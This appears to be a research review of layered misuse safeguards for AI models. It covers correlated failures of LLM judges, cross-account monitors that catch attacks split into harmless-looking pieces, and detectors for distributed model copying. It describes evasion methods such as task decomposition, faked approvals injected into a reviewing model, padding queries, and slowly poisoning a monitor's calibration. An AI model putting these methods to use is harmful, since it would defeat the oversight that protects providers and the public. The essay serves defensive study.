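*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five checks that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. One was a list of 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The test set included 560 dangerous actions that should be blocked. The fixed patterns missed 13.4% of these and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But when two judges each missed 10.5%, 5.2% of the dangerous actions got past both, nearly five times the expected 1.1%.

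To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang calculates how many independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate (the geometric mean), would have the same joint miss rate. This is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the average miss rate. For the two judges, it is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or 1.3 layers. The table uses a stricter rule, under which passing an action to a human reviewer doesn't count as stopping it.

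| Stack | Actual layers | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 2 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Three judges from one company | 3 | 1.5 |
| Four judges | 4 | 1.7 |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 2 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Fixed rules and four judges | 5 | 2.8, from only two joint misses |

By this count all four judges missed 3.4% of the dangerous actions. Had their errors been independent, the figure would have been about 0.03%.

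Using judges from different companies hardly helped. This fits *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that different models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. If this also holds for judges, improving them will make each one miss fewer attacks, but the attacks they still miss may overlap more.

A layer's individual score was also a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but it caught none of the attacks that any combination of three judges had let through. Before adding a layer, a provider should therefore test it on the attacks that its existing layers miss.

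Yang found no sign that fixed rules and judges fail together, but had too little data to establish that they fail independently. The test also included no attacks adapted to the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches, which leaves only the judges to catch it. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cases, mostly about cloud systems, that they weren't written for.

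In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used attacks that adapted to the defence. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a separate guard model, provided nearly all the protection. It cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. All seven together cut it to 2%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

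The other six layers are more informative about layering. The best one alone let 65% of attacks through, and all six together let 57% through. The separate tests would have predicted 47%, the share of requests on which all six layers failed. Multiplying the six attack success rates would have predicted 14%. That estimate is far too low partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts the same refusals six times.

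Layers may fail together because they share a weakness, such as relying on the same model, or because some attacks are harder for any defence to stop. Suppose a tenth of attacks are well disguised, and each of two layers misses half of those and 1% of the rest. Each layer misses 5.9% of attacks overall, so if their failures were independent, both would miss 0.35%. In fact, both miss 2.5%, even though their failures are independent within each group of attacks. Extra layers keep helping in this example, but each one only halves the number of disguised attacks that get through.

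Alotaibi and Ahmed find that this second explanation accounts for much of the overlap. Among the six weaker safeguards, controlling for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association between their failures. On a second model that refused more readily, it removed only 34%. Yang's estimates for the judges also vary, from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is measured. So a provider can't determine from either study how much of the overlap would disappear with better-designed layers.

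Alotaibi and Ahmed also show that a layer's q depends on the attack. The guard model let through 3% under one adaptive attack and 19% under another with about a thirtieth of the search budget. A provider that used the 3% figure in Lohn's formula would greatly overestimate its protection against the second attacker.

### What each layer costs honest users

Lohn acknowledges that defences can annoy users and slow down their work, but his formulas have no term for this. If each of n layers wrongly blocks a share f of harmless requests, and does so independently, the stack blocks

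1 − (1 − f)^n.

If each of 25 layers independently blocks 1% of harmless requests (f = 1%), together they block 22%. Constitutional Classifiers++ refused only 0.05% of queries in production. To stay within that rate, each of the 25 layers could block only about one harmless request in 50,000, which makes the weak layers in the first model much harder to build than they appear there.

Users lose less when the layers wrongly block the same harmless requests. Refusals did overlap in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack: the layers tested separately refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them, fewer than the 81 expected if their refusals had been independent. But the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone, because some layers changed the prompt or the model's behaviour for the layers after them. The model refused eight prompts without safeguards and 26 with only the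 guard model. Adding the other six layers raised refusals from 26 to 83 with no measurable gain in security. The prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would presumably meet fewer refusals.

Strict containment can also block harmless work. In Singh and Srinivasa's larger test, the sandbox without a delivery program prevented all the observed harm, but the agent completed only 12 of 24 harmless runs because the others required it to send something out.

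A provider can avoid some refusals of harmless requests by combining the layers' scores instead of letting each layer veto a request. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of a probe and a separate classifier, and set a single threshold so that the pair refused no more harmless conversations than either would alone. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the pair stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, although all were trained on similar data. The probe and the classifiers may make different mistakes because the probe uses the guarded model's internal activations, while the classifiers read the text.

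## Detecting one campaign across many accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to a group it believes was working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

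The attackers wrote a program that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to separate Claude agents. They told Claude that it was helping a security firm with a defensive test. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and only the attackers' program contained the whole plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

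Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) says that investigators identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic took ten days to map the whole operation, closing accounts as it found them.

More filters of the usual kind would probably not have stopped this campaign much sooner, because an innocent-looking request that passes one is likely to pass them all.

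### What a single conversation leaves out

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into permitted requests and combines the answers elsewhere. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, had a model split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions, then put the questions to eight other models. About 90% of the questions met no refusal at all. GPT-5.2 withheld information most often, but it refused only 2% of the questions outright and partly answered another 19%. Partial answers can still be useful to an attacker who is combining them.

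A better classifier for single requests wouldn't solve this, because honest users make the same requests as attackers. A network administrator, for example, also needs a list of the machines on a network. Any rule based only on the request has to refuse both the administrator and the attacker or help both.

An attacker can spread a campaign across many accounts so that each one shows little evidence of it. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and attackers send certain kinds of request twice as often as honest users do. One such request raises the odds that its sender is an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, which is still too low to act on. Each further request doubles the odds again if it counts as independent evidence, so after 20 of them the odds are about 10 to 1. If the attacker instead sends two requests from each of ten accounts, the odds for each account reach only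 1 in 25,000. The 20 requests still provide the same total evidence, but a monitor can use it only if it groups them together.

In practice, such requests are often correlated. A professional security tester also sends 20 of them, all for the same honest reason, so counting them as independent evidence would wrongly flag many testers.

### Remembering what one user asked

The simplest way to group requests is by account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) introduces a test of how much this helps a defender. The test measures misuse uplift, which is the share of harmful questions an attacker answers correctly with a guarded model's help, minus the share a weak unguarded model answers correctly alone. It also measures how well a monitor can distinguish the attacker's queries from harmless ones on similar subjects.

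Suitable questions were rare because they had to be ones that the guarded model refuses and freely available models can't answer. Otherwise, an attacker would have no safeguard to evade or no reason to use the guarded model. The researchers had a model generate 4,800 candidates by rewriting existing multiple-choice questions, then kept those that strong, compliant models agreed on, safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Fifty biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

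On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer only 1.3% of the time when asked directly, mostly because it refused. Accuracy rose to 50.6% when a weak model broke each question into parts, asked GPT-5 those parts and combined the answers. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. Some of the rise probably comes from guessing, since refusals are never correct but a weak model picking options at random will sometimes be right.

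Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would get 0.5. A classifier trained on examples of the attacks reached 0.89 for jailbreaks but only 0.76 for the pieces of decomposed questions.

They then gave the monitor a memory for each user. The first version kept only the most recent queries, fewer than 100, and failed once the attacker added enough harmless queries to push the revealing ones out of memory. The second kept the 30 most suspicious queries from a history of up to 400 and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained classifier and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B. Memory seems to help mainly when the model reading it is good enough to see how the queries are related.

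Harmless filler still drove up false positives in the second version. One likely reason is that the memory keeps only the oddest questions. Anyone who asks 400 questions will have asked 30 that look slightly odd, so heavy users are more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Per-user memory also requires the provider to trace every query to the user who sent it. In the worked example above, it would catch the attacker with one account but miss the attacker with ten.

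### Joining requests from different accounts

In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues first built an attack like the one Anthropic had described. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, received a complete hacking exercise and passed narrow pieces of it to GPT-5.2 agents. Each piece was presented as ordinary engineering work, and each agent started with an empty conversation. On ten hard exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself and about 37% with this help. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

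(GLM-5, a stronger open model, solved 90% of the same exercises alone. For tasks at that level an attacker doesn't need a guarded model, and no provider's monitor will have anything to find. Cross-account monitoring matters for tasks that freely available models can't yet do.)

Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads the request together with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
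2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Assign.** The software compares this list with the centre of every existing cluster, a group of related requests from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster if it's close enough, and the centre shifts a little to include it. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. Clusters that keep attracting the same requests merge.
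4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious requests, ranked by score and without exact duplicates.
5. **Escalate.** A language model reviews the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in its cluster, then allows or refuses it.

The last step, a model's review, happens only if the request's own score is high, though not high enough for outright refusal, or if the monitor finds that the sum of the cluster's k highest scores reaches a threshold. If k were 5 and the threshold 2.5, five requests from five accounts with scores of 0.5 each would trigger a review, although none would alone. The reviewing model is instructed to give more weight to a pattern that appears in several sessions than to repetition within one.

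The third step is what makes this fast enough for live traffic. Let d be the length of the embedding, H the number of past conversations and M the number of clusters. Comparing a new request with every past conversation takes about d × H operations, and rebuilding all the clusters from scratch takes on the order of d × H². Comparing it with the cluster centres takes only d × M, so the cost of one request is roughly

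s + d × M + M log M + e × C.

Here s is the fixed amount of compute the ordinary monitor uses, M log M is the compute needed to sort the clusters by similarity, and C is the compute needed for the language model's review. The variable e is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose d is 1,000 and the H past conversations number a million, grouped into M = 10,000 clusters. Comparing a new conversation with the cluster centres then takes about 10 million operations, against a billion for comparing it with every past conversation and 10^15 for a rebuild. If the next million conversations cover much the same subjects, H doubles and M barely changes. The saving would shrink if traffic kept spreading into new subjects, because each one adds a cluster to store and compare.

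C is the largest term, but it applies to few requests. For about 99% of traffic, response time stayed close to the ordinary monitor's.

### How many campaigns it caught

Brown and colleagues hid 50 of their distributed attacks among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, so the comparison shows what the clusters and shared memory added.

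| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, more lenient about false positives | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account, more lenient about false positives | 85.0% | 4.30% |

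At the same false-positive rate of 1.47%, the cross-account monitor caught about 11 more of every 100 campaigns than the ordinary monitor, but it still missed a third. The gain looks larger for honest users, because the ordinary monitor had to refuse more than twice as many harmless conversations as the cross-account monitor to catch 85% of campaigns.

The definition of "caught" is generous, because a campaign counts if the monitor refused at least one harmful request anywhere in it. A monitor that refused 1.47% of conversations at random would "catch" about 14% of campaigns with ten conversations each. One refusal also doesn't end a campaign unless the provider acts on the other accounts involved.

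The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, with the measure of detection time falling from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This result is for the setting with 4.30% false positives, not the one with 1.47%. The measure treats a missed campaign as detected at the very end, so the improvement comes partly from missing fewer campaigns and partly from catching the same ones sooner.

The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, which is a more serious worry for a large provider. With more traffic, every cluster probably collects more suspicious-looking requests by accident, which forces the thresholds up. A real deployment may well have thousands of harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the test stopped at a hundred to one. A provider could filter the traffic first, for instance by running the monitor only on conversations that involve computer security. Brown and colleagues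 say the monitor's usefulness depends on some filtering of this kind.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. The testers had far more help than a real attacker would, since they could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments and could wipe the monitor's memory of their earlier attempts.

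They found two main faults. Superficial changes in wording could scatter one campaign across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also remain in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by having the monitor check a set of related clusters instead of one, and by limiting the review to the most suspicious evidence.

Some testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with faked approvals and classifier results, and the monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. An 18% miss rate is high when attackers can keep trying. The reviewing model has to read text that attackers wrote, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection, like the agents it protects.

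Brown and colleagues also found an unexpected benefit in the exercise. People searching for an ordinary jailbreak tend to reuse variants of the same trick, even after switching to a new account, so their attempts end up in the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions, but additional text within one conversation stopped helping after about 8,000 tokens.

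This matters for attacks that rely on many attempts. Best-of-N sends thousands of altered copies of one request, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking triggers many flags. Both should be much easier to detect across accounts than within one, so a larger number of attempts can help the defender, though the test included neither attack. Attackers can make their attempts less alike, but that takes more work per attempt, and these attacks rely on each attempt taking little work.

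Decomposition attacks are harder for this kind of monitor to detect because the pieces of a plan needn't resemble each other. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of a robotics project split into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. A general-purpose embedding model represents these as three separate subjects. Liao and colleagues trained a 22-million-parameter embedding model to group questions that serve the same aim. It found related questions better than much larger embedding models did, and it helped every guard model they tested recognise more of the harmful ones. They propose it for monitoring and triage and don't claim that it stops attacks by itself.

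Finding requests that fit together doesn't establish that one person is collecting the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that even an ideal monitor has limits when a provider can't link an attacker's accounts.

### Refusing automatically or asking a person

At a million harmless conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means 14,700 wrong refusals. If another 100 conversations a day are harmful, about one in 10,000, and the monitor refuses all of them, fewer than 1% of its refusals are correct. A developer who starts 20 harmless conversations a day would get a wrong refusal every three or four days on average. Most wrong refusals would probably affect people whose honest work resembles an attack. The reviewing model's instructions include a warning that its policy can block legitimate defensive work.

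If people checked the refusals instead, 14,700 cases at five minutes each would take 1,225 hours, a full day's work for about 150 reviewers. To reduce false alarms to 100 a day, the provider would need a false-positive rate of 0.01%, nearly 150 times lower. Brown and colleagues report no results close to that rate, and the monitor would presumably miss many more campaigns at that setting.

In practice, the number of reviewers often determines how sensitive the monitor can be. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) accounts for this by fixing the rate of false alarms that a deployer can handle and measuring how much misuse a monitor catches at that rate.

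A provider can require more evidence for responses that do more harm when they are wrong. Wrongly refusing one request wastes a little of the user's time. Closing accounts on the same evidence could shut out thousands of honest customers a day, so a person should make that decision. Reviewers can also judge clusters of related requests instead of single conversations. If the grouping is right, two hundred requests may take little longer to judge than one.

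But human reviewers are too slow to be the only safeguard. An attacker making two requests a second can make 7,200 during an hour's wait for a reviewer. The provider could slow down every account in a suspicious cluster until someone has reviewed it. This gives the provider more time in the way Lohn's second model describes, but it also slows down any honest users in the cluster.

Automatic refusals also have to come at the right moment, because refusing too early interrupts work that is still harmless and refusing too late can't bring back stolen data. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on conversations in which a user had split up a harmful task. They counted a flag as timely if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the attack, typically a span of about ten messages. The monitors they recommend distinguished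 harmful from harmless conversations very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all the monitors did poorly at flagging within that span. These monitors could read the whole conversation, and the timing is presumably harder to get right when the pieces arrive through different accounts.

### The privacy cost of reading across users

When a cross-account monitor checks one person's request, a language model may read excerpts from strangers' conversations. An honest user can be refused because of what those strangers wrote, and would find it hard to discover or contest the reason. The monitor also has to store what people wrote. A provider can detect a campaign spread over a month only if it keeps a month of traffic, so shorter retention protects users' privacy but also helps patient attackers avoid detection.

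Anthropic's Clio offers one way to limit how much of this material people see. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that has a language model summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries and gives each group a title and description. Staff browse the groups without reading the conversations. For ordinary research, Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The model leaves private details out of each conversation's summary.
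- Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
- The model leaves private details out of the group descriptions as well.
- Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

In a check of 5,000 conversations, no group that reached the staff contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

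Anthropic has used Clio to find real campaigns. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues note that simple text matching would have missed several of the attempts they found.

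When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off two of the four privacy layers, the minimum group size and the final check. Authorised staff can also trace results back to individual accounts. Investigators have to know which accounts to close, and a minimum group size would hide small campaigns. Privacy in this mode depends mostly on who has access to the results and what they're allowed to do with them.

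Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. Designated staff review suspicious groups and may then read flagged conversations. Clio doesn't help detect rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it only finds patterns that many conversations share. It complements a live monitor but can't replace one, because regrouping past conversations after every new request would be too slow, as the calculation above shows.

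Even with the layers on, the protection isn't complete. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in the data it analysed, trying to learn the illness of a person whose age, gender and one symptom they already knew. The targets were invented medical chats placed among 1,000 real conversations on other subjects. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attack identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an informed guess. These runs left out the final privacy check, which the researchers tested separately and found unreliable.

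The danger shrank in larger datasets but didn't disappear. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, a cautious version of the attack identified the illness of only 2% of targets, but all of those identifications were correct.

In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published some of the resulting group summaries. Its outside auditors reported that they couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outsiders who plant conversations and then read the published results. In their view, Clio now protects privacy mainly because it is hard to insert enough conversations, potentially millions, and attackers who query models in bulk may already be able to do so.

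## When a campaign looks like ordinary use

The online cross-account monitor in the previous section starts from requests that look at least slightly suspicious, so it can miss requests made to copy a model, which may look ordinary. The copying campaigns described in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) used about 24,000 accounts. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026), one reseller network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

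Providers first try to link such accounts through payment details, network addresses and devices, but a careful attacker can remove those links. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asks whether the queries alone can then reveal that accounts are working together. The paper is an October 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, so others have had little time to check it. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and reports that 74 failed.

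### Harmless groups set the bar

Ordinary accounts can also behave alike. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send near-identical requests from several accounts. A monitor that looks for unusually similar accounts will therefore find some every week. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the provider has to set the threshold high enough that even the most distinctive harmless group stays below it in 99 weeks out of 100. A campaign triggers the alarm only if it stands out enough to cross that threshold.

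Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. It depends only on harmless traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. Four propositions, all standard statistical arguments applied to this problem, describe what the barrier implies.

If a group of harmless users sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign, an alarm will flag both equally often because their traffic is the same. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of harmless weeks. An alarm with a false-positive rate of α over all harmless weeks can then catch the campaign in at most α/π of the weeks when it runs. For example, if a matching group appears in one harmless week out of five and α is 1%, the alarm can catch the campaign in at most 5% of those weeks.

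The barrier should also rise with the number of harmless groups, since the most distinctive of 100 groups usually stands out more than the most distinctive of ten. If there are ν independent harmless groups a week on average, a campaign has to be more distinctive than all but a fraction α/ν of them. For 100 groups and an α of 1%, that means all but one in 10,000. This formula is only a rough guide, because in Khilar's own data the threshold for one of the main detectors stayed flat as the number of accounts grew.

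A campaign that differs only slightly from ordinary use can still give itself away over time. Let D be the average evidence from one week of campaign traffic (formally, the relative entropy between weekly scores with and without a campaign). The best possible test then needs about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, that is about nine weeks. An attacker who halves D by imitating users more closely doubles the wait to 18 weeks, but stays hidden indefinitely only if D is zero.

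A copier wants to devote a larger share of its queries to a useful subject than ordinary users do. According to the remaining proposition, the campaign that is hardest to detect uses real users' messages but includes those on the useful subject more often. Each message is then something an ordinary user would write, so only the proportions are unusual.

### Fifty-one extra queries in twelve weeks

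How far can a copier shift those proportions? Let u be the share of ordinary queries that are useful to the copier, and T the total number of queries the campaign sends. Ordinary accounts sending T queries would include about uT useful ones, but chance moves that count up and down, with a standard deviation of √(u(1 − u)T). Extra useful queries can hide in this variation. Since it grows only with the square root of T, so does the number of extra queries, m:

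m ≈ √(2u(1 − u) × T × ln(1/α)).

Khilar measured u at 1.48% for maths questions in a public log of conversations. A campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week sends 19,680 in twelve weeks. Ordinary users would include about 291 maths questions in that many queries, with a standard deviation of about 17. With α at 1%, the formula allows the campaign about 51 more before detection becomes possible. Sending four times as many queries would only double that allowance, to about 103.

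This calculation assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch. If it doesn't, the copier's accounts can pose as users with a strong interest in the subject, and the limit applies to the number of accounts. Only about 0.25% of weekly accounts in the log were such users. Among 100,000 accounts, an ideal monitor that could recognise these users, but not tell which were colluding, would leave room for about 14 extra accounts over twelve weeks. Each account could send mostly useful queries, so a copier can collect far more this way than the figure of 51 suggests.

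### A test on real conversations

To see how close real monitors come to these ideals, Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised internet address as an account. The development data covered about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, including 24 weeks for testing. Because tuning a monitor on the same weeks used to test it makes the results look too good, Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not been used in development.

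In each simulated campaign, 50 colluders (accounts under the attacker's control) replaced ordinary accounts. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or roughly 33 each, to match the volume of a typical account. The plain campaign used a public set of machine-generated maths problems. The monitor worked in four steps:

1. It turned each query into an embedding and combined each account's embeddings into a fingerprint of the subjects that account asked about.
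2. It compared the fingerprint with traffic from the four preceding weeks, so that popular subjects didn't count as unusual.
3. It looked for a group of accounts that differed from normal traffic in the same way.
4. It scored that group and raised an alarm if the score exceeded a threshold based on past weeks.

The third step determines whether an attacker can hide by padding, or mixing ordinary messages into each account. An account that spends half its queries on maths differs less from normal traffic than one that asks only about maths, but it differs in the same direction. Khilar's first detector gave more weight to accounts with large differences, so padded colluders were obscured by harmless users who focused on one subject. A later detector, hollowed selection, compares only the directions of these differences.

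On the untouched weeks, the three main detectors caught the plain campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost nothing on the development weeks. Hollowed selection still caught padded campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the set-up, but the other two main detectors caught none.

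The simplest alternative is to test all the traffic at once. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) compare the embeddings from a window of traffic with those from past harmless traffic and test whether the two differ more than harmless windows usually differ from each other. They evaluated this method on 14 pairs of attacker and normal query sets and describe it as a strong baseline for traffic from one user or many. It doesn't identify the accounts responsible, so staff would still have to find the colluders after an alarm.

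Khilar ran this test on the development weeks as the strongest baseline. It caught the plain maths campaign in 60% of weeks, against 93% for Khilar's first detector, and raised false alarms in 11.6% of harmless weeks, against 0.7%. When thresholds were adjusted afterwards to give both a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rates were 58% and 80%. Yet the method of Liu and colleagues ranked campaigns above harmless weeks better across all thresholds (AUC 0.94 against 0.88). The first detector's main advantage was that a threshold set on past weeks still worked in later ones. Khilar had also designed it on these weeks, so the comparison probably favours it somewhat.

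### What hiding costs the copier

A copier who avoids detection but learns little hasn't gained much, so Khilar trained a small model on the questions and answers each campaign would collect and tested it on 400 school maths problems. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of them. The gains below come from 3,000 queries. The detection results come from the untouched weeks, except those for the rewritten problems, which come from the development weeks.

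| Campaign | Weeks caught by hollowed selection | Gain in maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 100% | 10.4 points |
| Half maths problems, half ordinary messages | 50% to 96% | 7.6 points |
| Maths problems rewritten to sound like users | Almost none | 4.4 points |
| Real users' messages, half of them about maths | At most 4% | 2.2 points |

Campaigns that evaded every detector kept at most 42% of the plain campaign's gain. They ran short of questions that were both useful and typical of real users. When a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrote 5,000 maths problems in users' style, only 7.9% passed a classifier for user messages. A stronger model might write many more that pass, so this shortage may be a weakness of the test more than a lasting protection.

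The 42% also comes from just one student model, one benchmark and two training runs per campaign. A gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 problems. When Khilar used a student that already had some mathematical skill, 100 maths questions raised its score by 9.8 points, and 900 raised it no further. The student seems to have learned mainly how to present its answers. Padding did not measurably reduce this student's gain, so stealth hinders the copier only when it needs many useful answers to teach a missing skill.

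Even a successful alarm may come late. By the end of the first week, when the monitor first checks the traffic, the plain campaign had already gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 it gained from 10,000 queries. False alarms also build up with weekly checks, and about a quarter of the harmless runs produced at least one within 16 weeks. A stricter version of Khilar's test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, but it took three weeks to catch the plain campaign, and Khilar did not run this test on hollowed selection.

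### A few colluders among many accounts

Colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these weekly tests, but fifty colluders among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. In larger populations, where colluders were 2.5% of accounts or fewer, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably at an acceptable false-positive rate. This is the most important negative result for a large provider, because the provider would have to run the monitor under these conditions.

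As colluders fell from 20% to 0.5% of a population, the first detector's catch rate fell from 100% to zero because it could not find the right accounts. When Khilar scored the true set of colluders directly, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size. Dividing the population into small windows made detection harder. With only one colluder in each window, there was no group to find, and every detector failed in all 352 such tests.

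The theory supports this explanation. In the hardest campaign in the table, half of the queries are about maths, compared with 1.48% in ordinary traffic. Khilar's formula gives about 1.4 units of evidence per query, on the same scale as D. A test with α at 1% needs 4.6 units, so an ideal monitor watching the right accounts could detect the campaign after three or four queries. The real monitors, which searched every account, almost never caught it.

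A provider can find colluders much more reliably if it has already identified some by other means. In one test, software started with 30% of the colluders and added the accounts most similar to them. It recovered 96% to 100% of all the colluders in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. Actual results would be worse, because the test used thresholds that a real provider couldn't set and assumed a known campaign size. The test still suggests that queries are more useful for extending a list of suspect accounts than for starting one.

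### Poisoned calibration

An attacker can poison the calibration of a monitor that learns its threshold from recent traffic. The attacker starts with a few queries and slowly increases the volume, so the monitor includes them in its baseline for normal use. By the time the campaign reaches full size, these earlier queries have already raised the threshold.

Khilar tested the detectors on the untouched weeks with a campaign whose volume had increased gradually over the eight preceding weeks. Hollowed selection's catch rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the first detector's fell from 80% to 2%. The third detector, which examines several groups at once, went from catching 89% to catching none.

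Keeping a longer history doesn't stop campaign traffic from raising the threshold. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate sits at the 99th percentile of past scores, so if high-scoring campaign traffic makes up more than 1% of the record, it determines the threshold. One contaminated week is 2% of a 50-week record.

The provider could use a frozen record from before the campaign began. On the development weeks, this raised the first detector's catch rate against a slow campaign from 12% to 44%, but it gave false alarms in 5.2% of harmless weeks. Frozen records also go out of date as people's interests change. Thresholds that Khilar set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks instead of 1%. Khilar advises keeping both frozen and rolling records and checking how far the thresholds move. That should expose some slow campaigns, though staff would still have to decide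 whether a moving threshold reflects an attack or a change in what customers want.

### Customers who look like copiers

A company choosing an AI model may run a benchmark, a fixed list of test questions, through several accounts. Its queries look just like those of someone copying the model. Both send many questions on a narrow subject that ordinary users rarely raise, and both save the answers. They differ only in what they do with the answers afterwards.

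Khilar simulated harmless groups running a set of school maths questions. On the untouched weeks, hollowed selection flagged groups of ten accounts every week and groups of three in 34% of weeks. The first detector flagged the harmless groups in 87% to 88% of weeks, about as often as it caught real copying. A benchmark covering many subjects had triggered that detector in only 2% to 7% of the development weeks.

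The first detector flags groups of accounts that move together towards an uncommon subject. Khilar had expected it to recognise machine-generated training questions, but on the development weeks it caught 94% of campaigns with questions written by people and 79% of those with generated questions. Here too, a person should review the alarm before the provider closes any accounts.

### Copiers who pass on real users' requests

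A company trying to copy another company's model can send it real questions from its own customers instead of inventing convincing ones. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot AI of relaying requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, and giving them Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of those answers for training. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day.

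Anthropic describes a similar relay at DeepSeek, which selected requests from people using certain coding tools. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026, but doesn't say how many were relayed. Xiaomi allegedly replayed saved conversations between its own model and users, sending more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts. Xiaomi didn't use Claude's answers to serve those users.

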